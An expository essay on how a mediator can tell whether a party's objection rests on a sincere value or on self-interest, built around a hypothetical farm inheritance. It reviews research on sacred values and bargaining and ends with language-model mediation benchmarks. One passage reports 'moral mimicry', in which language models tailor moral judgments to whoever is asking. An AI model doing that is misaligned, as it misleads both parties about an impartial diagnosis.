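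People judge more evenly when they have nothing to gain. In *Self-allocation bias in performance-based cooperative decisions is driven by self-interest*, Zhang, Yong and colleagues (2026) had 71 students divide money between the members of a pair according to how well each had spotted prime numbers. Sometimes the student was in the pair, and sometimes the pair was two other people. The researchers arranged the scores so that both members did equally well on average, so an impartial judge would have given each about half. The students split the money about evenly between two other people but gave themselves more when they were in the pair.

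A follow-up with 62 men separated the people who had done the work from the people who would get the money. The size of the share depended on whether the person dividing the money would receive some of it, while whose work had earned the money made no clear difference. The bias seems to have come more from wanting the money than from overrating one's own work. But the scores were shown on the screen, whereas people in a family can also disagree about who did what.

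A person's view of what strangers should do is a poor guide to what she will demand for herself. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, asked 72 students how two imaginary people should divide money they had earned through effort, talent and luck. The students then earned money in similar ways and had five minutes to agree with a partner on how to split the joint total, or both got nothing for that round. The researchers compared each student's first offer with four common fairness principles, including the one the student had favoured beforehand.

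In 131 cases the student's own principle differed from the one that would pay most. Only 18.3 percent of those offers followed the student's principle, and 51.1 percent followed the most profitable one. The pattern depended heavily on who had earned more:

| First offers where principle and profit conflicted | Followed own principle | Followed most profitable principle |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.3% | 51.1% |
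| Student had earned more than the partner | 3.3% | 91.8% |
| Student had earned less than the partner | 32.8% | 6.9% |

Opening offers are partly tactical, so these figures probably understate how much the students cared about their principles. Luhan and colleagues also asked again about imaginary people after the bargaining, and only 34 of the 72 students still favoured the same principle. If Ana gives one answer about the orchard and another about the farm, her stake may be influencing her answers, or she may never have had a settled view.

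She can also see where the question about the orchard is leading and tailor her answer. But according to *Alchemies of the Mind*, people who give inconsistent reasons look worse to others and to themselves. The mediator can therefore ask about several cases, including some where the principle would hurt her. Perhaps she hopes to buy a field that has been in a neighbour's family for a century, which she couldn't do if family land must never be sold. Her conduct before the dispute is even harder to fake. If she voted eight years ago to sell her grandparents' cottage, the mediator should ask what was different.

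Elster notes that people also lose credibility when their reasons fit their interests too neatly. A skilled bluffer will therefore choose a principle that suits her only roughly, which makes her harder to catch. The students who had earned less than their partners behaved somewhat like this. An equal split would have paid them most, but they typically asked for something halfway between that and letting each person keep what they had earned. So a small gap between what Ana's principle requires and what she wants doesn't prove that she is sincere.

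### Adding up the answers

None of these answers is conclusive, but Bayes' rule shows how much each should change the mediator's view. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for disputes like this one. Ana's objection counts as value-driven if she would still object without her stake, and as stake-driven otherwise. She may badly need a home in either case.

The mediator starts at even odds. Ana says that she would still object to a sale if she received an equal home nearby. Suppose she would give this answer with probability 0.8 if her objection is value-driven and 0.3 if it is stake-driven. The probability that it is value-driven is then

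(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Next she says that she would hold the same view if she were the heir in the city. This is weaker evidence, because it is easy to say yes. If the probabilities of that answer are 0.7 and 0.4, and the two tests are independent, the same calculation, starting from 0.73, gives about 0.82.

Ana's two answers are independent if, once the mediator knows what is driving her, her answer about the new home gives no further clue to her answer about changing places. This is rarely true. If she bluffed about the home, she will probably bluff about the city. If she has sincerely talked herself into a convenient principle, she will pass both tests for the same reason. She will also want to sound consistent, having just said that she would still object.

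Suppose that if Ana is driven by her stake and has already claimed she would object anyway, the chance that she also claims she would hold her view in the city is 65 percent rather than 40 percent. Her second answer then raises the probability only from 0.73 to 0.74. Asking ten more questions of the same kind would add little. The mediator would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as the vote on the cottage.

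The result also depends on the guess that people with only a stake would say 30 percent of the time that they would still object. If the figure were 60 percent, Ana's first answer would raise the probability to 0.57 instead of 0.73.

### Which mistake costs more

The mediator should decide how to act on such a probability by considering the harm each mistake would do. If it treats one of Ana's values as a stake, it may insult her so badly that she walks out. The opposite mistake wastes meetings.

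Suppose that treating a value as a stake does three times as much harm as the reverse mistake, which does one unit of harm. If *p* is the probability that values are involved, proceeding as if only stakes are involved has an expected harm of 3*p*. Proceeding as if values are involved has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, which is lower whenever *p* is above one quarter. In general, if treating a value as a stake is *k* times as harmful as the reverse, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*).

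With the illustrative figures, and treating the tests as independent, Ana's possible answers lead to these decisions:

| With an equal home nearby | As the heir in the city | Probability that values are involved | Proceed as if they are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still objects | Same view | 0.82 | Yes |
| Still objects | Different view | 0.57 | Yes |
| Accepts a sale | Same view | 0.33 | Yes |
| Accepts a sale | Different view | 0.13 | No |

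If Ana would still object to the sale even if she had a new home, the mediator doesn't need to ask her about changing places, because it should proceed as if values are involved whatever she answers. If she would accept the sale, the probability that values are involved drops to 0.22, just below the threshold, and her answer about the city could reverse the decision. Proceeding as if values are involved means taking her principle seriously before anyone discusses compensation, while still considering the house.

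The factor of three is a judgement, and it will differ between disputes. If the bank is going to take the farm next month, the wasted meetings may be the worse mistake. If they were twice as bad as the insult, the threshold would rise to two thirds. Ana's answer about changing places would then matter even if she still objected after being offered an imaginary home, because saying she would see things differently as the city heir would lower the probability to 0.57, which is below the threshold.

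A low threshold also gives people a reason to bluff. If parties learn that the mediator will treat a demand as a matter of principle when there is only a one-in-four chance that it is, more of those with only a stake will say they would object anyway. If the share of them who say so rose from 30 to 80 percent, the answer would carry no information. According to bargaining theory, any procedure can reward honesty only to a limited extent, but the mediator can give more weight to answers backed by a sacrifice, such as accepting a ban on selling the farm or giving up the neighbour's field.

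## When a party says something is not negotiable

Suppose Ana ends a session by saying that the farm is not negotiable. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, distinguish three things that such a claim can mean. Ana may be stating a real constraint, so that no offer would change her mind. She may be using a tactic to get better terms. Or the farm may be a pseudo-sacred issue, meaning that it is tied to a sacred value but she would still trade it in some circumstances. (A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods.)

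She would probably use the same words in each case. If the constraint is real, the mediator should consider only agreements that keep the farm in the family. If she is bluffing, the mediator should help her back down without embarrassment. If the issue is pseudo-sacred, the mediator needs to learn which circumstances would change her answer, but careless questions about that can make her angrier and less willing to settle.

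### Winning concessions by having no choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains how negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But the buyer could make a binding $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

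Few people can arrange such a bet, but many can put their reputation at risk. In another of Schelling's examples, union leaders convince their members before wage talks that negotiators who get much less than $2 are incompetent. The leaders can then truthfully tell the company that they might lose their positions if they accept $1.60.

A principle can also commit a negotiator to a position. Schelling points out that nobody can commit very firmly to a wage of $2.07½, because a slightly lower figure would look just as reasonable. A principle such as profit sharing is easier to defend, since a negotiator who abandons it discredits it for the future. If Ana demanded $600,000, Ben could ask her to accept $590,000, but he can't ask for a slightly smaller version of "family land must never be sold".

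The tactic can also leave both sides stuck. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post and each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) builds a formal model on Schelling's idea that people can commit themselves because they would lose something by backing down. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but many families with a farm to divide do not.

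A commitment that began as a tactic can become real. If Ana has told all her neighbours that she will never sell, she would lose standing by selling, even if she said it only to pressure Ben. Schelling also thought that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A mediator that tried to prove Ana was bluffing would therefore be looking for something she may not know herself. Keeping the sessions private is more useful, because it makes it easier for her to back down.

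### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Schelling's buyer wants the house for as little as possible, but someone with a sacred value may refuse money because she finds the exchange itself wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred value for money or another ordinary good, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred values.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave 228 people a story about a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between two sick boys. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he decided after long thought. The researchers then combined participants' answers to a set of questions into an outrage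 score from 1 to 7.

In the taboo version, outrage averaged 1.51 when the manager quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. It reached 5.71 when he spent the money on the hospital after long thought. In the tragic version, participants were less outraged when he decided slowly (3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37).

A person can lose moral standing just by considering a taboo offer. If Ben offers Ana money in front of their relatives, she has good reason to refuse at once, even if she would have liked a week to think about it. A quick, angry refusal in front of others is therefore poor evidence that she would never accept.

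Communities also differ about which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The socialists also disliked some ordinary purchases. A mediator can't assume that Ana sees selling farmland as an ordinary transaction just because most people do.

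### Values that yield to examples

People often call a value absolute without having thought about the exceptions. Baron and Leshner studied this in seven experiments in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They use "protected value" to mean a value that people say they would not give up for any benefit.

In one experiment, 63 people said whether actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species could ever be acceptable. The researchers then asked some of them to try to think of a benefit that would justify the action. Among participants who were challenged this way on half the items, the share of values they called absolute fell from 48 to 34 percent on those items and hardly changed on the others. In an earlier experiment with more answer options, the overall share fell only from 57 to 54 percent, which could have been chance. People who thought of an exception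 often changed their answer, but most could not think of one.

Low probabilities had a clearer effect. Baron and Leshner asked people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some consumers or wipe out wild species. Among answers from people who had said such harm was unacceptable at any probability, 43 percent still favoured approval when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. That fell to 7.5 percent when the chance of harm was one in ten. People who gave the harm infinite weight would have rejected even the smaller risk, unless they treated one in ten million as zero.

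Baron and Leshner call these values "strong opinions, weakly held" and suggest that similar questions could help in negotiations. But a person who admits an exception may still require an enormous benefit before making one. Ana might sell the farm to pay for a child's operation but still refuse to sell it for an extra $50,000.

### A logging dispute on sacred land

Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested what happens when the parties can walk away without losing much. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over an invented forest. One student represented a company that had bought the right to cut down trees in four groves. The other represented a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. Each pair had to settle how many groves the company would cut, whether it would clear them or take only the most valuable trees, and how many educational facilities it would pay for.

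Before the talks, some pairs wrote passionately about the principles that would guide them. The others wrote a neutral paragraph about how they would approach the negotiation. The researchers also varied the strength of the outside alternative, which was to go to court. Each side believed it had a 25 percent chance of losing in the strong condition and a 75 percent chance in the weak condition. Both members of a pair had the same kind of alternative.

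| Outside alternatives | Essay before the talks | Pairs with no agreement | Average joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Principles | 21% | $5.20 million |
| Strong | Neutral | 4% | $5.57 million |
| Weak | Principles | 0% | $5.48 million |
| Weak | Neutral | 8% | $5.10 million |

When negotiators had strong alternatives to a deal, pairs who had written about principles reached agreement less often and had worse joint outcomes. They also liked and trusted each other less. When the alternatives were weak, the essay made no statistically significant difference. Students with stronger views about the environment or business followed the same pattern as moderates. Tenbrunsel and colleagues concluded that people stand on principle when they have a strong alternative to a deal, and that "pseudo-sacred" is often a more accurate word than "sacred" for the issues they won't negotiate.

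The experiment was small for such a broad conclusion. The 21 percent failure rate represented about five pairs, and the 4 percent rate represented one. The students were also taking a negotiation class, and the goal of the exercise was to reach deals. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* adds that negotiators with something real to lose would probably hold out more often.

The scoring causes a bigger problem. The tribe's negotiator lost up to 800 points for each grove logged and gained 400 for each educational facility, so the instructions had already set how much the sacred land was worth relative to other gains. The researchers counted each of the tribe's points as $1,000 so they could add up the two sides' results. On that scale, the best joint outcome was $5.88 million and required the pair to agree to logging in all four groves, so a student who saved every tree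 would have lowered the joint outcome. The experiment shows that thinking about principles can obstruct a deal, but it can't show how people behave when they hold land sacred themselves.

### Peace offers with money attached

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises in question. The researchers counted people as "moral absolutists" if they rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their own people. By this test, the land was sacred to 46 percent of the settlers, Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return were both sacred to 54 percent of the students, and the right to return was sacred to roughly 80 percent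 of the refugees.

Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. For example, one third of the settlers considered a plan in which Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorb no refugees. Another third considered the same plan with $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The last version offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. That concession would have changed little in practice, since the plan already kept the refugees out of Israel.

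The added benefits reduced anger and support for violence among settlers and students who had only a strong preference, but increased both among absolutists. This also happened when the benefit was a life free from war instead of cash, and when a third party would pay. Most people in the refugee survey were absolutists, and their responses followed the same pattern.

In a symbolic concession, one side gives up something it values, but the other side gains nothing material. In the surveys, such concessions made absolutists less hostile. When Israel gave up a sacred claim or apologised, the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by almost half. A Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to about a quarter. The evidence was weaker in some comparisons, and people who were less hostile did not necessarily accept the deal. The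 concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions seem to have mattered for their own sake.

In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) put similar ideas to political leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas refused a deal without a right of return, and refused more emphatically when the offer included American aid. He said that an apology would be important "but only as a beginning", because his people had also lost houses and land. Other leaders also treated a symbolic concession as a condition for serious talks about material issues.

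Later work supports the finding but does not test it independently. *What Sustains Wars*, a review that draws on Atran's research programme, warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that supporters of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba showed less activity in a brain region linked to deliberate control when making choices about sacred values. That fits the idea that they were not weighing costs and benefits, but the evidence is indirect and does not show how they would respond to an offer.

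### Refusing money and giving way under pressure

Atran and Axelrod reject the view that sacred values are only pseudo-sacred. An economist can always explain a refusal by saying that the person is holding out for something worth more, such as glory, but Atran and Axelrod argue that this explanation predicts nothing. The logging experiment does yield a prediction, that people will compromise when their alternatives get worse. The two groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether people will trade a sacred value.

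However, Ginges and colleagues added money to a deal, while Tenbrunsel and colleagues changed what would happen without one. When the tribe had a weak case, it would probably lose in court, and the company could then clear all four groves. The tribe's negotiator would therefore have put the sacred land itself at risk by refusing to compromise, but could save two groves by giving up the other two. That choice is closer to a tragic trade-off than to a taboo one.

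The same person can therefore behave in both ways. Ana might be insulted by an offer of an extra $50,000 for the farm, yet sell one field to stop the bank from taking everything. Selling the field would mean giving up some family land to keep the rest, so it wouldn't show that she was after money all along.

This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. The students may have compromised simply because their score sheets rewarded it, and they were playing a part, while the survey respondents were speaking about their own lives. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to study people with real sacred values and vary whether failure would mean losing money or losing the sacred thing itself.

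A mediator should be careful about treating firmness as a sign of sincerity. If Ben could live comfortably through five years in court and Ana could not, he can be more rigid about his principle because he has less to lose. Tenbrunsel and colleagues suggest asking parties to appraise their alternatives realistically. A mediator can do this for both Ben and Ana, but it should not exaggerate Ana's chances of losing to make her give in. Tenbrunsel and colleagues leave open whether anyone should encourage people to trade what they hold sacred.

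### Offering money as a test

The survey results might tempt the mediator to test Ana by offering her more money. The mediator would conclude that she had a strong preference if she softened, and that the farm is sacred to her if she became angry.

This test can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. In the earlier calculation, treating a value as a stake did three units of harm, mostly by insulting Ana, and the opposite mistake did one. Let *p* again be the probability that values are involved. Suppose the offer always reveals the truth but insults her just as badly when the farm is sacred. Its expected harm is then 3*p*, the same as if the mediator had skipped the test and assumed that only money mattered. Treating her principle as real from the start has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, which is lower whenever *p* is above one quarter.

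The test is also less accurate than this assumes. Ana can pretend to be outraged to get a higher offer. If she says "ten million dollars", she may be refusing rather than naming a price she would accept. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, found that people's answers to questions about taboo trades are better understood as expressions of disapproval than as valuations, even when they answer in money.

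An offer could anger Ana even if the mediator calls it hypothetical. All the deals in the surveys were hypothetical, and they still made absolutists angrier. If the mediator presents the offer as real when nobody intends to pay, it is also lying to her. If Ben has a genuine offer and insists on making it, the mediator can pass it on, but it should first find out how Ana is likely to react.

### Gentler questions

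A private question that offends Ana less can be worth the risk. If it did one unit of harm instead of three and always gave the right answer, its expected harm would be *p*. Asking would then be better than treating her objection as a matter of principle without asking, as long as *p* is below one half. Real questions are less reliable, so the mediator should stop asking at a lower value of *p*.

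The mediator could begin with the question that Ginges and colleagues used to identify absolutists, and ask whether any benefit to her family, however great, could make a sale right. This avoids naming a sum or suggesting that she would profit personally. The mediator should also avoid suggesting a payment when it asks about an equally good home. "Would you sell if Ben bought you another house?" presents the house as payment for giving up her principle. The mediator can instead ask her to suppose that she already owns a house nearby, and then ask whether a sale would still be wrong.

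If she says that nothing could justify a sale, the mediator can ask her to look for an exception herself, as Baron and Leshner did. It can also ask about small amounts and low risks. Would she let the power company buy a strip of land beside the road? Would she mortgage the farm to repair the barn, at a slight risk of losing it? If she already has a mortgage, she has accepted such a risk before. The mediator should ask what made that risk acceptable, and should not present the mortgage as proof that she is a hypocrite.

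The mediator could also ask Ana about a choice between two things she holds sacred. Suppose her parents also wanted their children treated equally, or she could keep every field only by never speaking to her brother again. She can think about such a choice for a long time without disgracing herself. When Baron and Leshner asked people about conflicts between two protected values, respondents saw nothing immoral in sacrificing one for the other in about two thirds of cases. Some denied that they would ever have to choose, and Ana may do the same.

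Ana's answer also depends on the wording. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic. If Ana agrees to sell after the mediator calls the money "security for the next generation", the mediator may have learned only that the phrase persuades her. It should describe the sale as a tragic choice only if the conflict is real, and check that she still agrees when it states the terms plainly.

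The mediator can also ask what Ben is willing to acknowledge. He might say that Ana kept the farm going while he lived elsewhere, and that he understands why she can't think of it as an asset. If she then becomes more willing to talk, even though he has offered her nothing material, that is some evidence that money was not the main obstacle. It may also mean that she wanted recognition, which is a stake too. Ben has to mean what he says. When the American defence secretary apologised for abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, he blamed a few soldiers and defended the values of the United States. Atran and Axelrod write that many people in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology.

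Even if the mediator never learns whether Ana was bluffing, it can help her find a way to agree. Schelling advises negotiators to show an opponent how a moderate concession fits what she said before. Atran and Axelrod give the example of Japan's surrender in 1945, when the United States kept its demand for "unconditional surrender" but let the emperor keep his title. Ana could decide that "never sell family land" forbids a sale to strangers but allows her to buy out her brother, or to let him keep a few fields. She needs an interpretation she can defend to the neighbours who heard her say "never".

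## How well language models diagnose a dispute

An AI mediator would have to make this diagnosis from what Ana and Ben write. Researchers have tested some of the skills involved, namely when language models (the systems behind chatbots) step into a dispute, how people rate the models' messages, and how well the models infer what each side wants most. In none of these studies did a model have to judge whether a party was defending a value or a stake. The evidence on diagnosis is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from models that were already old by late 2026.

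### Choosing when to step in

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o with human annotators. The researchers wrote 50 short disputes over things like parcels, noise and land, and for each one the model and the humans chose from 13 kinds of intervention, such as narrowing the issues or suggesting a break. Evaluators who did not know which choice was whose preferred the model's in 22 cases and the humans' in 19, and rated the other nine a tie.

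The model had a clearer lead in writing messages. Evaluators rated its messages at least as good as the human ones in 84 percent of cases. The model wrote them using the kinds of intervention the humans had picked, so the figure mostly reflects its prose. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and neither they nor the evaluators had trained as mediators.

Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* that a GPT model intervened more in disputes that were frustrating or ended in deadlock. In the team's fuller paper, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes between people playing the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. After each exchange, it rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.16 in those the parties settled. These averages include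 ratings from late in the conversation, when a deadlock is easy to see, so they may overstate how early the model can spot one.

GPT-4 also had to give a reason for intervening and could choose from escalation, impasse, miscommunication and unreasonable demands. None of these distinguishes a seller who thinks a refund would be unjust from one who just wants to keep the money.

The team then recorded 98 live disputes with human novices as mediators, and worked out afterwards where GPT-4o would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closer to the model's, 11 percent ended in deadlock, compared with 29 percent in the other half. But the model never took part, so this does not show that it would have prevented any deadlocks. In a calm dispute, the human and the model will probably both stay silent, which counts as matching timing, and calm disputes tend to settle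 anyway.

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test of timing. Its benchmark contains 1,661 conversations in which people from different countries argue over a value, such as what makes a good neighbour. GPT-4o-mini wrote the conversations, using differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Two simulated speakers chat about neutral subjects until an instruction makes them clash at a chosen turn. Lee and colleagues set aside 158 conversations and asked six models to name the turn at which a mediator should step in.

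The right answer was always one of the six turns from the third through the eighth, so a random guess among them would be right 16.7 percent of the time. The six models scored between 11.3 and 35.8 percent, and five of them scored lower when told to reason step by step.

Lee and colleagues blame a "positional prior", a tendency to pick turns by their place in the conversation. Most of the models tended to pick an early turn, usually between the second and the fourth, whatever the speakers had written. For five of the six models, the chosen turn contained fewer phrases typical of conflict, such as "that's just wrong", than the other turns.

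Further training on the other 1,503 conversations raised the scores of three of the smaller models to between 91.8 and 98.1 percent. These models may partly have learned the habits of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote both the training and the test conversations. The simulated speakers also quarrelled because they were instructed to, unlike people in real disputes. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their original low scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

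Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that a model can encode information about a speaker without using it in its reply. Each conflict began with one of three attitudes to the other culture: overlooking differences, treating them as a threat, or assuming that everyone is alike underneath. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify this attitude from the internal activity of three models. The classifiers were about 95 percent accurate just before a model wrote its reply. By the end of the reply, accuracy in the model's final layer had fallen to 83 percent, and the replies often did not suit the attitude. If the same is true of values and stakes, a model's messages are a poor guide to its diagnosis, and an evaluator should ask for the diagnosis directly.

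### Guessing what each side wants

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing diagnosis. It uses 40 simulated disputes based on real conflicts, keeping only those that ended in deadlock three times in a row without a mediator. Each simulated party had a private starting stance and divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each issue mattered to it. The mediator saw only the background and the conversation, so it had to infer the parties' starting stances and priorities.

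The best of eight models closed 34.4 percent of the gap between the agreement the parties reached without a mediator and full agreement. On average, the models closed 41.3 percent of this gap in disputes over sales and other transactions, but only 16.6 percent in disputes within organisations.

Yun and colleagues scored the level of agreement and the timing and effect of each intervention, but not what the mediator had inferred about the parties. Those scores can't stand in for a measure of diagnosis, because a mediator could identify both sides' priorities correctly and still make bad proposals, or misread both and succeed with a vague compromise. *ProMediate* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also measures response speed and changes in agreement, and rates how well a mediator handles problems such as emotion and breakdowns in communication.

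Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms to settle and checked their written reasoning for beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five strongest preferences and got the direction right, such as wanting a lower price. By the middle of the negotiation, buyers who had received a ranked list of the seller's priorities were right more than about 70 percent of the time. Buyers without the list did worse but still beat chance. The 70 percent therefore mostly reflects how well the models used information the researchers had given them.

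Accurate beliefs did not guarantee good decisions either. Sellers got worse deals on average when only they had a list than when neither side had one.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's reading of what negotiators write with a Bayesian estimate of their preferences. This made the estimates more accurate in negotiations between several parties.

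A model can correctly guess a party's priorities without identifying the motive behind them. Ana might give the farm 90 points out of 100 because she believes that family land must never be sold, or because she has nowhere else to live.

### Finding the values in an argument

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studies how people use moral values to support demands in German texts, including parliamentary debates, letters to newspapers and court reports. It counts a passage as moralising if the writer invokes a value to support a stated or implied demand. A neutral description of research on child poverty would not count.

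Five models and five people judged the same 150 passages. The models called 59 percent of them moralising, more than the three experts (38 percent) or the two student assistants (23 to 24 percent). In the corpus's own labels, which came from a longer review, the figure was 49 percent. People also disagreed about what counts as moralising.

The models seem to have relied heavily on vocabulary. Some wrongly labelled neutral descriptions as moralising because they contained words like "duty" or "responsibility". When the models missed a moralising passage, it was usually because they had missed the demand in it, especially when the writer only implied it.

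The models were much better at stating what a writer wanted than at marking the phrases that express a moral value. Human annotators rated the accuracy of the models' versions of the demands at 4.27 out of 5 on average. The models scored at most 0.22 out of 1 on marking the phrases, even when partial matches counted, though some of those errors concerned only where a phrase begins or ends. Models like these would probably report Ana's position more reliably than the value behind it. Even a perfect score would not show whether she would hold that value if she had another home.

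### Where a model is likely to go wrong

A model that relies on moral vocabulary may mistake a conflict of interests for a value disagreement when the parties describe it in moral terms. It may also make the opposite mistake, such as when a resident morally objects to gambling but talks about parking.

The model may also side with whoever is talking to it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. In a private session with Ana, the model would read only her account. It might conclude that she is acting on principle and Ben wants money, then conclude the reverse after a session with Ben. None of the mediation studies tests this directly, but an evaluator could easily do so by presenting the same facts once as Ana's account and once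 as Ben's.

A model may also mistake an unfamiliar value for self-interest. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that training mainly on English text can bias models towards the values of rich Western societies. Such a model might readily accept "equal heirs must be treated equally" as a principle, but look for a hidden motive behind a duty to one's ancestors. In Yun and colleagues' simulations, mediators did worse as the parties' cultural profiles moved further from American norms. This is consistent with that concern, but the researchers measured agreement between the parties, not the accuracy of the mediators' diagnoses, and the parties were language models following short cultural descriptions in English.

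Finally, a party who knows the tests can prepare for them. Ana could ask a chatbot which answers would make her seem sincere about a principle, then rehearse until her answers about the equal home and the cousins' orchard are consistent. An AI mediator is more vulnerable to this than a human one, because Ana may be able to practise on the same model until it gives the diagnosis she wants. Past conduct, such as the vote on the cottage, is safer evidence only if the mediator can check it.

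### What simulated disputants can show

Real disputes make poor test cases because mediation is usually confidential and nobody knows the parties' motives for certain. Simulations avoid both problems. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AgentMediation, a system they built in which language models play the mediator and the parties. They started with 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court and simulated over 14,000 mediations, varying features such as the parties' behaviour and the cause of the dispute.

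When all parties were told to compete, 11 percent of mediations succeeded, compared with 99 percent when all were told to collaborate. Chen and colleagues point out that these patterns match theories of human conflict. But a model told to put its own interests first will naturally refuse to settle, so the result may show little more than instruction-following.

The more informative results came from parties instructed to put others first. They scored 75.5 out of 100 for consensus but only 53.4 for satisfaction, so they often accepted terms they did not much like. A mediator that checked only whether people agreed would miss their dissatisfaction. However, the satisfaction scores are not very reliable. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the language model that judged satisfaction had an agreement of 0.358 with legal experts, who agreed with one another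 no better (0.344).

Chen and colleagues also sorted disputes by cause, into information, resources, misconduct, legal issues and external events. None of these categories covers a disagreement about values. An evaluator could add one that does, but would still have trouble simulating people who deceive themselves. A simulated Ana who is instructed to want money and talk about principle is lying knowingly, whereas the students in the lawsuit experiment believed their own biased estimates.

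Simulations are therefore more useful for identifying bad mediators than for confirming good ones. A model that can't identify a party's motive when the party's script spells it out is unlikely to do better with a real person. A model that succeeds may only be good at detecting lies. If the same model plays both party and mediator, it may also recognise motives unusually easily because they are expressed the way it would express them.

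### A test with known motives

An evaluator could build a better test by fixing each party's motives before writing any dialogue. Asking people about their priorities afterwards is less reliable. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a trial of AI mediators that could see both sides' priorities. In that trial, the priorities sellers stated before and after the dispute had a correlation of only 0.58.

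Each test case would have a hidden file containing the answers to the two counterfactual questions. Those answers determine whether the correct label is value disagreement, conflict of interests or mixed dispute.

The evaluator would then write each dispute once in moral language and once in practical language, without changing the motives, so that a model couldn't succeed by counting moral words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method. One of its templates adds a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, but leaves the events unchanged.

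The text must also contain evidence of motive, or the model can only guess. In one version, Ana might have voted to keep her grandparents' cottage even though selling would have paid off her debts, and in another, she might have voted to sell. Trained mediators who have not seen the labels should check that the clues are sufficient. The evaluator should also include some cases without clues, where the right response is to admit uncertainty.

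The diagnosis should stay the same if the evaluator swaps the names Ana and Ben, or changes who speaks first or who is talking to the model. But it may have to change if the heirs swap roles and keep their principles, because each would then be arguing against their own stake.

A model can give stable answers and still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every dispute mixed will pass every name-swap test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas, found that training can make moral judgments more consistent without making them better. The evaluator must therefore score accuracy as well as stability. The test cases should also include parties who have studied the diagnostic questions, and values from several cultures, described by people who hold them.

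To test whether a model can detect sincere self-deception, the evaluator would need real people and could adapt the typing experiment. Participants would say what split they think is fair, then receive a role at random and write an argument for the split they now prefer. The model would read the arguments and identify the people whose views had changed since they learned their role. Comparing its answers with the participants' original views would show how well it detects real bias, though only when the stakes are small.

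### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model labels 300 disputes, 100 of each kind. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| True kind of dispute | Labelled value disagreement | Labelled conflict of interests | Labelled mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value disagreement | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Conflict of interests, in moral language | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| Conflict of interests, in practical language | 6 | 35 | 9 |
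| Mixed dispute | 35 | 10 | 55 |

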